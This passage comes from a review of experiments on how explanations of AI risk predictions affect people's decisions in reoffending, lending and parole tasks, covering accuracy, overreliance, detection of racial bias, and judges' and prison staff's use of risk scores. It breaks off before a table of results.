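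People who predicted reoffending without AI were right 63.7% of the time. Showing people an AI prediction, with or without a rule explaining it, did not change accuracy significantly. When the task was to predict income, both AI groups did better than the group without AI, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = .28). Alufaisan and colleagues note that, without a group that saw only the prediction, they could have wrongly credited the explanation with the improvement.

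The rules did not significantly change agreement with the AI either. With or without a rule, participants had some ability to spot the AI's errors, following right advice more often than wrong advice. They did this better on income than on reoffending. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. Of these, 13 were predicting reoffending, 10 without rules and 3 with them. The numbers are too small to show that rules did harm, but the researchers had expected the opposite pattern.

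The quality of the AI may explain why its advice helped with income but not with reoffending. For the defendants whom participants saw, the AI averaged 69.2% accuracy, only 5.5 percentage points above people working alone, so even someone who copied every prediction would have gained little. The income model averaged 83.9%, so following its advice could help more. Moral stakes are not needed to explain this difference. They also cannot explain why rules failed to help, because rules added no detectable benefit on income either, where no one's freedom depended on the answer.

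The study could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so rules may have had a small effect that it missed. Participants also worked quickly, taking a median of 18 minutes for all 60 cases, or 18 seconds per case, including the confidence rating and the feedback. Adding a rule did not meaningfully lengthen response times, so many participants may have barely read it.

The timing of the AI's prediction could also matter. Participants saw it together with the case, which *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls a one-step workflow. In a two-step workflow, people decide for themselves before they see the advice. The paper cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) in which the two-step workflow made people less likely to agree with the AI, so agreement rates from the two designs are hard to compare.

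### Reoffending and forest cover

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used the two-step workflow to test explanations on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. Each participant judged 32 cases, and the model's confidence was high on some and low on others. For each task, one group saw no explanation, and each of the other groups saw one of four kinds. These were counterfactuals; feature contributions, which are a form of saliency explanation; feature importance, which shows how much each feature affects the model's predictions across all cases; and nearest neighbours, which are similar cases with recorded outcomes.

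Wang and Yin judged each kind of explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, recognise when the model was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. To assess trust, they looked for both overtrust and undertrust, which correspond to overreliance and underreliance.

The effectiveness of the explanations differed greatly between the tasks. Wang and Yin's *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022) extended the work with three experiments, using models of two levels of complexity. Many of the explanations met none of the three criteria when people knew little about the task. When people knew more, feature contributions met more of the criteria than other explanations did, even when the model was complex.

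Wang and Yin attribute the contrast to prior knowledge. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. People can check an explanation against what they already know. Most will suspect a mistake if a bar chart shows that a defendant's many priors lowered his risk score, but few will know whether it makes sense that an area's elevation made spruce less likely. Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, likewise describe people weighing the AI's information against their own intuition, which may come from knowledge of the field or earlier experience with the task.

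This knowledge was only what participants believed they had. The unaided participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment also had ordinary ideas about crime, yet they were wrong about more than a third of defendants. Familiarity may help people follow an explanation without making them good at predicting reoffending.

The familiar task, predicting reoffending, also had higher moral stakes, so people may have read the explanations about defendants more carefully. Comparing these two tasks cannot separate this possible effect from the effect of knowledge. However, explanations worked better in the high-stakes task, which is evidence against the idea that high stakes make them useless.

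### Attributions and counterfactuals for the same defendants

Ibrahim and colleagues compared attributions with counterfactuals in more detail. They recruited 738 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed answers from the 559 who passed the attention checks and gave usable responses. Each participant saw 30 defendants and rated how likely each was to commit another crime before trial, on a scale from 0 to 10. That question is narrower than the two-year outcome in the COMPAS data, so if the researchers scored the answers against that outcome, they tested participants on a slightly different question from the one they had asked.

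The AI was a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. It used six features, including age, priors and the current charge, but not race or gender. Participants saw the defendant's race and gender as well, because judges normally have that information.

One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw the model's risk score. The other four groups saw the profile, the score and an explanation. Two of these groups saw SHAP attributions, which listed the features that raised or lowered the score. One saw the full lists in order of importance, and the other saw only the top feature in each direction. The last two groups saw three counterfactuals for each defendant. One group saw what the researchers call "diverse" counterfactuals, in which any of the six features could change. In the other group's counterfactuals, only age, number of priors and degree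 of charge could change.

The researchers measured accuracy with a prediction score:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − (fᵢ − oᵢ)²)

Here N is the number of defendants, fᵢ is the participant's forecast for defendant i as a probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A rating of 7 counts as a probability of 0.7. It scores 0.91 if the defendant reoffended and 0.51 if he did not. The gain then measures how much of the distance between unaided people and the model a group covered:

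gain = (S of the group − S of people without AI) / (S of the model − S of people without AI)

A gain of 0 means the AI did not help, and a gain of 1 means the group did as well as the model.

| Shown with the defendant's profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and full attribution lists | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and top feature in each direction | 0.75 | 0.47 |
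| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and counterfactuals limited to three features | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All four explanation groups did better than people without AI, but none did significantly better than the group that saw only the model's score. Every group scored below the model's 0.80.

A participant who rated every defendant 5 would score exactly 0.75, whether or not the defendants reoffended. The published gains imply that people without AI scored about 0.71, which is worse than this trivial strategy. The formula penalizes confident errors heavily, so participants may still have had some idea of which defendants were riskier. But their ratings were poor estimates of probability, and explanations did not improve them any more than the risk score alone did.

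When the model wrongly rated a defendant high or low risk, people who saw diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions than people who saw only the score (p < .05). No other explanation had this effect. Diverse counterfactuals did not raise overall accuracy, so if they helped people when the model was wrong, they may have made predictions worse when it was right. A developer who wanted to reduce overreliance might accept that tradeoff, but the evidence for it is weak because this was one positive result among many tests.

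Participants' comments suggest how a counterfactual might expose an error. One person usually lowered the rating when the counterfactual showed that the model would have scored the defendant lower at a slightly different age. Another noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score for having *more* juvenile charges, which made no sense.

Other participants stopped reading the counterfactuals because they involved extreme changes in age or very large numbers of convictions. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) had generated them at random within broad limits, allowing any age from 18 to 96, rather than looking only for the nearest change. Closer counterfactuals might have worked better, so the low gains may reflect DiCE's settings more than counterfactuals in general. One participant raised the deeper objection that the examples showed how the model could have decided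 differently but not why it decided as it did. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues studied how judges respond to counterfactual explanations.

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how far the model moved people's forecasts:

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

Here p is the participant's forecast, b is the average forecast for the same defendant by people without AI, and r is the model's forecast. If b is 0.4, r is 0.8 and p is 0.6, the influence is 0.5. In every group that saw the model's score, including the one without explanations, the model had more influence on participants who happened to see more accurate predictions. People could therefore adjust their reliance to some extent without an explanation.

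Participants were much worse at describing what they were doing. Only the group shown diverse counterfactuals gave accuracy ratings that tracked the model's actual accuracy, and only the group shown full attribution lists could judge its fairness. People's confidence did not match their performance in any group. Those who found the explanations more useful did not predict any better.

### Identifying the features behind a prediction

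An explanation might improve understanding without improving decisions. *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis (Delaunay, 2024), compared attributions, rules and counterfactuals on the COMPAS data and on obesity data. The study recruited 280 participants through Prolific and divided them into 14 groups of 20, seven for each task. For each task, six groups saw one of the three kinds of explanation as either a chart or a text list, and one group saw only the AI's prediction.

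Delaunay used stacked bars for all three kinds of explanation to make the comparison fair. In one obesity rule, the first bar showed that a family history of obesity alone predicted "obese" with 50% confidence. Adding an age between 23 and 26 raised the confidence to 71%, and adding a lack of physical activity raised it to 90%. For an attribution, each bar showed how far a feature pushed the prediction towards one class or the other. For a counterfactual, each bar showed how far changing a feature would move the prediction towards another class.

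Each participant made predictions about four people. After seeing the AI's prediction, they picked the features that they thought the AI had used, and could then revise their answer. Delaunay compared these choices with the features in the explanation:

precision = features both chosen and in the explanation / features chosen

recall = features both chosen and in the explanation / features in the explanation

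If an explanation contains five features and a participant picks four, three of them correctly, the precision is 3/4 and the recall is 3/5.

Precision differed between the kinds of explanation on the reoffending task (p < .001), but recall and participants' ratings of their own understanding did not. All three differed on the obesity task. Rules had a median precision of about 0.9 on obesity, while attributions were above 0.5 on both tasks. Counterfactuals were at about 0.3, no better than no explanation. Participants given rules also felt they understood the obesity model best. Across the study, however, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with precision or recall.

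The precision measure puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage. A counterfactual names only the features that would have to change, so it doesn't show whether the model used others. Participants added features they expected to matter, and these were counted as errors even when the model might have used them. Delaunay acknowledges that counterfactuals would be better suited to a test in which participants predict the model's output after a change to the case. The measure also shows only whether people can identify the features in an explanation, not whether they know how the model combines them.

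The format of the explanation also mattered, although mainly in the obesity task. Text helped people find the relevant features in attributions and rules, while charts helped with counterfactuals. Charts also increased people's confidence in their predictions. A study that compares a rule in text with an attribution in a chart may therefore partly measure the difference between text and charts.

Delaunay suggests that explanations had stronger effects in the obesity task than in the reoffending task because participants knew more about the causes of obesity than about prisoners. In the experiments by Wang and Yin, reoffending was the more familiar task, because the alternative was predicting forest cover. Explanations worked better on the more familiar task in both comparisons, although reoffending had higher stakes than forest cover but not clearly higher stakes than obesity. This favours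 prior knowledge over stakes as the reason for the difference, but does not settle the matter, because the obesity data also had more features (15 compared with 8), which gave explanations more to clarify in that task.

### Predicting the drink-driving limit

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested people's understanding of an AI system by asking them to predict its conclusions. The system was a simulated app that used a standard formula to determine whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Its five inputs were the units of alcohol drunk, the drinking time, the driver's weight and gender, and whether the driver's stomach was full or empty.

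The 127 participants first made 40 predictions and received feedback after each one. The feedback took a different form in each group:

- The counterfactual group read what would have changed the result, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit.
- The causal group read sentences such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units".
- The control group read only "John is over the limit".

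Everyone then made 40 more predictions about new drivers without feedback or explanations. Across both stages, the counterfactual group predicted the app's answers more accurately than the control group, but not significantly more accurately than the causal group. The counterfactual group still liked and trusted their explanations much more than the causal group did.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
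|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The causal group was slightly more accurate but less satisfied than the control group, although neither difference was significant. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people have learned. A developer who chose between causal and counterfactual explanations by asking users would see a large advantage for counterfactuals, but the counterfactual group was only 2.2 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

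The causal sentences were not fully rule-based explanations. A reader told that "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" does not learn whether other people who drank 4 units would also be over the limit. Warren and colleagues make the same distinction and contrast the low satisfaction ratings for causal sentences with more favourable results for general rules in earlier research.

Between the two stages, participants' accuracy also improved on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which each had only two values, but not on questions about units, weight or drinking time. This happened in all three groups, so explanations did not cause it. The difference may still matter when people predict reoffending, because age and number of priors are both quantities. Someone who reads "with 3 priors, he would have been low risk" may not learn where the cutoff is for a defendant of a different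 age.

The task concerned a legal limit, but participants did not decide whether anyone could drive or should face punishment. The right answer was whatever the app had concluded, so they also could not rely too much on bad advice. The results are therefore evidence about how people understand a system, and they don't show how people would judge a person with its help.

### How the three kinds rank

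For decisions about defendants, the evidence slightly favours attributions over counterfactuals. In Wang and Yin's work, feature contributions did best when people knew the task, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, attributions had somewhat higher gains than counterfactuals. But the model's score without any explanation had the highest gain, so that experiment doesn't support adding an attribution if the goal is overall accuracy. Diverse counterfactuals are the better candidate for catching wrong scores, provided other researchers can replicate the result.

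It is harder to tell how rules compare with the other explanations. Rules came first in Delaunay's test of which features people could identify, but Alufaisan and colleagues found no benefit for decisions and did not test another kind of explanation. Wang and Yin and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test rules in their experiments. Delaunay compared all three kinds of explanation on reoffending, but with only 20 people in each group, and found no significant difference in how often people switched to the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

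## When an explanation reveals discrimination

An explanation may show a judge that the system would have labeled a defendant differently if the defendant were white. That is a reason to object even if the defendant later reoffends, so measures of accuracy cannot capture the value of such an explanation. Experiments in this area test whether people notice the unfairness, and whether they still want to know about it when a fair decision could cost them money.

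### Four explanations of one prediction

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers how fair a model's predictions about COMPAS defendants were. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. It used race (African-American or Caucasian), age group, degree of charge, number of priors and juvenile convictions.

The researchers trained one version of the model on the original data and another on data altered by a program to reduce racial bias. The weight on being African-American fell from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 would mean race had no effect. Accuracy barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.6%.

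Each participant saw one of the two models and one of four styles of explanation. The paper illustrates the styles with Iliana, an African-American defendant aged 18 to 29 with a juvenile record but no adult convictions. The original model predicted that she would reoffend.

| Style | What the explanation said |
|---|---|
| Input influence | One plus sign for being African-American and four for being 18–29, where more plus signs mean a higher risk |
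| Demographic | 55% of African-Americans, 40% of Caucasians and 58% of people aged 18–29 reoffended |
| Sensitivity | If Iliana had been Caucasian, or older than 39, the prediction would have been "not likely to reoffend" |
| Case-based | Ten people in the data were identical to Iliana, and six of them reoffended |

Sensitivity explanations are counterfactuals, and input influence is a kind of saliency that covers the whole model. Dodge and colleagues did not test rule-based explanations. They call the input influence and demographic styles global because these styles describe the model or its data in general. They call the other two local because those concern one defendant.

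Suppose the toy risk score from earlier also added 3 points for Black defendants. A Black 22-year-old with 3 priors would score 21 and be high risk, while a white defendant with the same record would score 18 and be low risk. A sensitivity explanation would reveal that race changed the Black defendant's label. A Black 22-year-old with 6 priors would score 33, or 30 without the extra points, and be high risk either way. His sensitivity explanation would not mention race, although the model penalised him just as much. An influence chart would show the 3 points for both Black defendants, but neither could tell from it whether race had decided his label.

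A sensitivity explanation helps a judge decide whether race changed the result for this defendant. A global explanation is more useful to a court deciding whether to use the model at all. In the original model, changing only the defendant's race changed 23 of about 1,000 test predictions, so a judge who saw only sensitivity explanations would rarely see a sign that the model was biased.

### How fair the predictions seemed

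Each participant judged six defendants using the two-step workflow. Two of the defendants were chosen because changing their race would have changed the original model's prediction. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly.

Participants rated the debiased model as fairer than the original (p = .03). They also rated the race-dependent cases as less fair than the others (p < .001). This gap was larger with sensitivity explanations than with input influence explanations (p = .02). It was also larger than with demographic explanations, but that difference was not significant (p = .07).

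Race may not fully explain the lower ratings for race-dependent cases. All of these cases were close calls, with the original model's confidence averaging only 52%. One participant who saw a case-based explanation objected to the weak evidence, complaining that little more than half of the identical defendants had reoffended. Case-based explanations also tended to receive the lowest fairness ratings overall, although the differences were not quite significant.

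Dodge and colleagues expected sensitivity explanations to be especially good at exposing the original model's bias. Their first analysis did not support this (p = .66). The effect became significant only when they accounted for participants' views on using race to predict crime (p = .03).

About a third of participants considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it, and this group did not rate the original model as less fair than the debiased one. The others gave sharply lower fairness ratings when they learned that race had changed a prediction, and one participant called it "racial profiling". Participants who approved of using machine learning in decisions gave higher fairness ratings, particularly when they saw global explanations.

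The result about views on race is plausible but tentative. The researchers reached it by trying complex statistical models and removing terms that were not significant, with only about 20 people in each combination of model and explanation. They also measured these "prior" views after participants had judged all six defendants, so reading that race decided a case may have made some participants more opposed to using it.

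Participants received $3 whatever they answered, and no defendant's bail depended on their ratings. The experiment shows that many people recognise discrimination when an explanation states it plainly and they have nothing to lose by objecting. It does not show that they would decide differently, or that they would look for such an explanation if they had a reason not to.

### Choosing not to know

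People sometimes avoid information that would make a selfish choice harder to justify. Economists call the freedom this gives them "moral wiggle room". In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber studied it with a dictator game, in which one participant decides how much money another receives. Participants were less generous when they could stay uncertain about what their choice would lead to. Larson and Capra confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009). Participants could find out how their choice affected the other person just by clicking a button, yet they chose to remain ignorant.

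AI advice creates a similar opportunity, because a lender can see a prediction without looking at the reasons for it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether people take this opportunity. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of default.

Chan's 2025 registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, called for 2,500 Prolific participants to each consider two borrowers and approve either one loan or both. The AI was a neural network, and the most detailed explanation used SHAP to show how financial factors, race and gender had contributed to the high-risk borrower's rating. The decisions carried real moral stakes because the borrowers were real, and a participant's response would determine what happened to them if the researcher randomly selected it.

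According to a summary of *Preference for explainable AI* by the online research library Altiorem, participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50 in half of the conditions. In the other half, they received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same incentive as the lender.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants with the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem's summary says they avoided explanations more often by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies that avoidance rose from about 45% to about 54%.

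A person might skip an explanation because reading it takes time and does not seem to help. One of Chan's comparisons helps rule this out. For some participants, the borrowers differed by whether their phone numbers were odd or even instead of by race and gender. The bonus was the same, but the difference in avoidance almost disappeared. It also faded when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. People with money at stake seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination in particular.

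Even so, most of the avoidance had another cause. Nearly half of the people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, although discrimination earned them nothing. They may have been uninterested, in a hurry or satisfied with the risk score. The experiment supports moral wiggle room as an explanation for the extra avoidance of about 9 percentage points.

Chan also asked participants to judge others who had accepted a biased recommendation, and let them pay a small amount to reduce those people's bonuses. Participants with the repayment bonus who had accepted such advice lost 13.3% of their earnings on average. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the recommendation. Other people evidently did not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, so it may mainly ease the decision-maker's conscience.

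A $1 bonus is a small temptation, and participants did not have a loan officer's career or legal duties. A real lender could lose far more by rejecting profitable advice, but could also face a discrimination claim for following it. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how often professionals would avoid explanations. The finding is also recent and comes from a single experiment, although the earlier dictator games make it more credible.

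### Explanations that people undervalue

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants predicted whether an earlier borrower had repaid a loan and could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. They stated the most they would pay, and a randomly drawn price determined whether they bought it. Under this method, people do best by stating what the explanation is worth to them.

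In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's example, the AI had labelled a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because the certificate gave them a reason to doubt the label only if the gap had caused it.

An invented example illustrates the possible benefit. Suppose the employment gap caused the label for half of the borrowers with such certificates, of whom 80% repay, and heavy debt caused it for the other half, of whom 30% repay. Someone who knows about the certificates but not the cause of each label does best by predicting repayment for everyone, and is right 55% of the time. With explanations, the same person can predict repayment for the first group and default for the second, and is right 75%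 of the time. But someone who knows nothing about the certificates may expect both groups to default, in which case the explanations don't change their predictions.

After participants received the private information, the amount they would pay for an explanation fell by 25.6%. It should have risen, because the information was what made the explanation useful. People seem to have treated the information as a substitute for the explanation. When Chan's tutorial guided people through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%. But the tutorial may also have raised it by giving people the impression that Chan considered explanations important, so the increase is weaker evidence of better reasoning than the fall is of an error.

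Decision-makers may therefore ignore explanations even without a moral reason to avoid them. This matters most for professionals, because a judge or loan officer often has information about the case that the system lacks.

### If everyone had to see the explanation

If explanations were compulsory, decision-makers could not avoid them and then claim not to have known about the bias. Chan's registered design included a group that always saw the explanation, alongside groups that never saw it or could choose whether to see it. When explanations revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to favour equal treatment of the two borrowers. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most participants who saw evidence of bias still did not choose equal treatment.

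Compulsory explanations can make decisions less equal. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, which could act as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The AI was a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased against women. Some groups saw an attribution chart with every prediction and could not decline it.

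The researchers measured gender parity as

parity = share of women approved / share of men approved

In the first round, the AI approved two of the five women and three of the five men who applied, which gives a parity of 0.67, where 1 means equal approval rates.

The charts helped people recognise that the AI was unfair when gender was visible, but not when the bias operated through the university. In both cases, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, so parity fell. Participants had no financial reason to favour men, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped them rationalise the AI's unfair advice. A study that measured only accuracy would have counted the charts as a success, because accuracy rose as parity fell. It rose because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid on time less often.

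Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the AI approved women at a much lower rate than men. This led participants who saw charts to approve more women, but did not significantly change decisions among those without charts. When the bias came from the university, charts and disclosure together improved both parity and participants' recognition of the unfairness. The charts seem to have helped once participants knew what to look for.

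This suggests displaying the bias itself beside each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 lay participants who granted or denied parole to candidates based on COMPAS records. The advice and the bias charts were simulated. On average, a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates differed by 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with AI advice, and 11.1 with advice and a bias chart.

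However, participants judged 8 candidates without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and small samples produce larger differences by chance. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average difference of about 27 points between the races after judging four candidates of each. The difference would be about 19 points with eight of each and about 14 with sixteen. Chance alone would produce most of the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers were not a problem, but this calculation suggests they were. A fair test would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

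The content of a compulsory explanation also matters. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. All 83 participants saw the candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. A second group also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw its accuracy along with charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed how the model worked.

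The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Its overreliance was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

A rule-based explanation would have shown the discrimination in one line: if the candidate is a Black man, predict failure. The rule has no exceptions, and a reader would not need to compare cases or interpret a chart to understand it. A rule would be less revealing if the model used a proxy, such as attendance at a particular women's college, because only readers who recognised the college would see the bias.

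## Judges and prison staff using risk scores

Most participants in studies so far were lay people who did not have to answer for their decisions. A judge may have to justify a decision in court or on appeal, and prison staff may have to defend an assessment to a judge. Judges and prison staff also know the work better than lay participants, so they might use an explanation more skilfully or feel they don't need one.

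### Eight judges and a pretrial score

In 2022, Yacoby and colleagues published interviews with eight sitting US state court judges, who had spent an average of 16.4 years on the bench. All eight worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that advises courts on whether to release a defendant before trial.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system with nine factors, including age, pending charges and missed court dates. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), its weights appear to be logistic regression coefficients rounded to whole numbers. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6. One reflects the defendant's risk of being arrested on a new charge if released, and the other the risk of missing a court date. A separate flag marks a high risk of arrest for a violent crime. Local officials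 choose which release conditions go with which scores. In the study, the recommendations ran from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

Yacoby and colleagues built cases from real charges and criminal histories in an Iowa county, with invented names, races and dates. The judges thought aloud over Zoom and completed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour. For each defendant, they saw the record and the recommendation and chose a release condition. They then saw the counterfactuals and could change their choice.

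There were only nine factors, so a program could try every possible change, one factor at a time. It kept the changes that would have led to a different recommendation. The judges' instructions gave the example of a man arrested for being drunk in public. The PSA recommended D for him, which meant release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks.

| Change to the defendant's record | Recommendation |
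|---|---|
| One missed court date in the past two years instead of two or more | B instead of D |
| No earlier sentence of incarceration | C instead of D |
| Aged 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older | E instead of D |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | F instead of D |

The first two changes appeared in a box on the left for less restrictive recommendations, and the other two in a box on the right for more restrictive ones.

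### Hypotheticals mistaken for facts

All eight judges at first thought the defendant's record had actually changed. One asked whether he now had only one missed court date and wanted details of a pending charge that existed only in a counterfactual. Another saw changes in both directions and asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

The wording may have encouraged this. The screens, reproduced in Yacoby and colleagues' appendix, state each counterfactual in the present tense: the severity "decreases from D → B if" a factor "changes from" one value to another. The screen labeled the changes hypothetical, but it also described them as "additional information" and asked judges to decide again. In a courtroom, that phrase usually means new facts about the defendant. "He would have received B if he had missed only one court date" might have caused less confusion.

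The counterfactuals did not alter the judges' decisions. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them. One judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

The first four judges had received little guidance on how to use a counterfactual, so the researchers gave the other four a live presentation with worked examples. All four could then say what the counterfactuals meant, but they still misread them when they reached the cases, and still ignored them after the researchers corrected the mistake.

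Eight judges are too few to show how most judges would respond, although their agreement is striking. The study also had no comparison group and did not test rules or attributions. An attribution might have helped one judge, who objected that a young man with no criminal history had a score of 2 for "new criminal activity". The judge thought this meant the current charge, but the score concerns future arrests, and Yacoby and colleagues think the man's age had probably raised it. A bar chart showing the effect of age could have cleared this up.

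### Judging the defendant as he is

The judges ignored the counterfactuals mainly because they had to decide about the actual defendant, and nothing about him had changed. They were right that a court should not detain a man for a conviction he does not have. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who did so after misreading a counterfactual would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

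But a counterfactual explanation shows the judge how far the tool's recommendation depends on one fact, and does not require a decision about an imaginary defendant. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training made this hard to see. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if someone had acted differently, whereas these counterfactuals changed a past that the defendant could no longer affect.

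That account does not cover every legal hypothetical. Yacoby and colleagues themselves mention employment discrimination cases, in which a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the employee's race had been different. The employee could not have chosen another race, but the question tests the manager's reasons, much as a counterfactual explanation tests a risk score. The judges' objection therefore fails as a general argument against counterfactuals about fixed characteristics.

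Even so, judges may often have been right to leave the decision unchanged. Suppose the man arrested for drunkenness had no excuse for missing two court dates. Learning that he would have received B with one missed date gives the judge no reason to be more lenient. If his lawyer shows that he missed one of them because he was in hospital, the counterfactual becomes useful, because the PSA recommends B for someone with one missed date. One judge described a similar use, in which a defendant had turned his life around since an old missed court date. He said this would happen at a hearing, where lawyers can supply such details, and not in a decision made on paper. The study used only paper files, so judges had little opportunity to use counterfactuals this way.

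The researchers had also hoped judges would rely less on a recommendation that a small change could overturn. This is a weaker argument for showing counterfactuals, because any system with thresholds will have some defendants close to them, and being close does not make a recommendation wrong. A jump of several levels is more suspicious, and the same judge said it would make him question the calculations behind the PSA.

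An explanation was of little use to some judges because they gave the advice little weight. One had "pretty much disregarded" the risk scores and preferred to read the risk factors. Another considered the PSA invalid for domestic violence cases. Yet some of the judges who said they concentrated on the facts also deferred to the PSA when its scores were very high or very low, or to be consistent. One believed he had been asked to follow its recommendations, although the training left the decision to judges while warning that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

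Judges may also rely less on individual details than they believe. The wish for individual treatment is common in law, and the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, claimed a right to it. But *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model on each judge's decisions and found that small, readable formulas generally captured them. Some judges differed substantially in how they treated similar defendants. These formulas need not describe how the judges reason, but they suggest that details outside the court data rarely change the outcome.

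### Risk scores in real courts

The eight judges made no real decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of judges who did, the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises the same trial as finding that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions. Much of the 70% agreement therefore probably came from cases where judges would have made the recommended decision anyway, rather than from reliance on the PSA.

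Risk scores had more influence on sentencing in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. A judge may have a good reason for this leniency, since youth can make someone more likely to reoffend but less to blame. An explanation such as "high risk because he is 19" could then lead the judge to discount an accurate score, which an accuracy test would count as underreliance.

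Some departures from the advice are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' departures in Virginia were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

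None of these studies compared kinds of explanation. Field experiments on risk scores are also rare, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) found full public results for only one, the PSA trial. A search of preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that showed explanations to judges, probation officers or parole officers, though journals may contain one. The closest match was Daish and colleagues' parole experiment, which used non-expert participants.

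### Prison staff and RisCanvi

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), the prison professionals were more willing to change their minds. The experiment used a version of RisCanvi, which Catalonia's Justice Department introduced in 2010. Staff complete its 43 items from prisoners' records and interviews, usually every six months. The score for violent reoffending uses 23 of them. Experts set the original weights by hand, but for the experiment the researchers used a logistic regression, which raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.76.

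Portela and colleagues recruited 541 lay residents of Catalonia through Prolific. They also recruited 25 data scientists and data science students, 4 criminology students, and 39 professionals through the Justice Department. Participants estimated the risk that each of 11 released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Each case combined details from several similar prisoners, so that no participant saw a real person's file. Most participants then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own, while a control group of lay participants worked without it. Some groups saw the risk as a probability, and others saw it as a score from 0 to 10 that compared the prisoner with other prisoners.

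The table gives the average AUC before and after participants saw the algorithm's estimate. The 39 professionals took part in two groups, and the second group saw screens that referred explicitly to violent reoffending.

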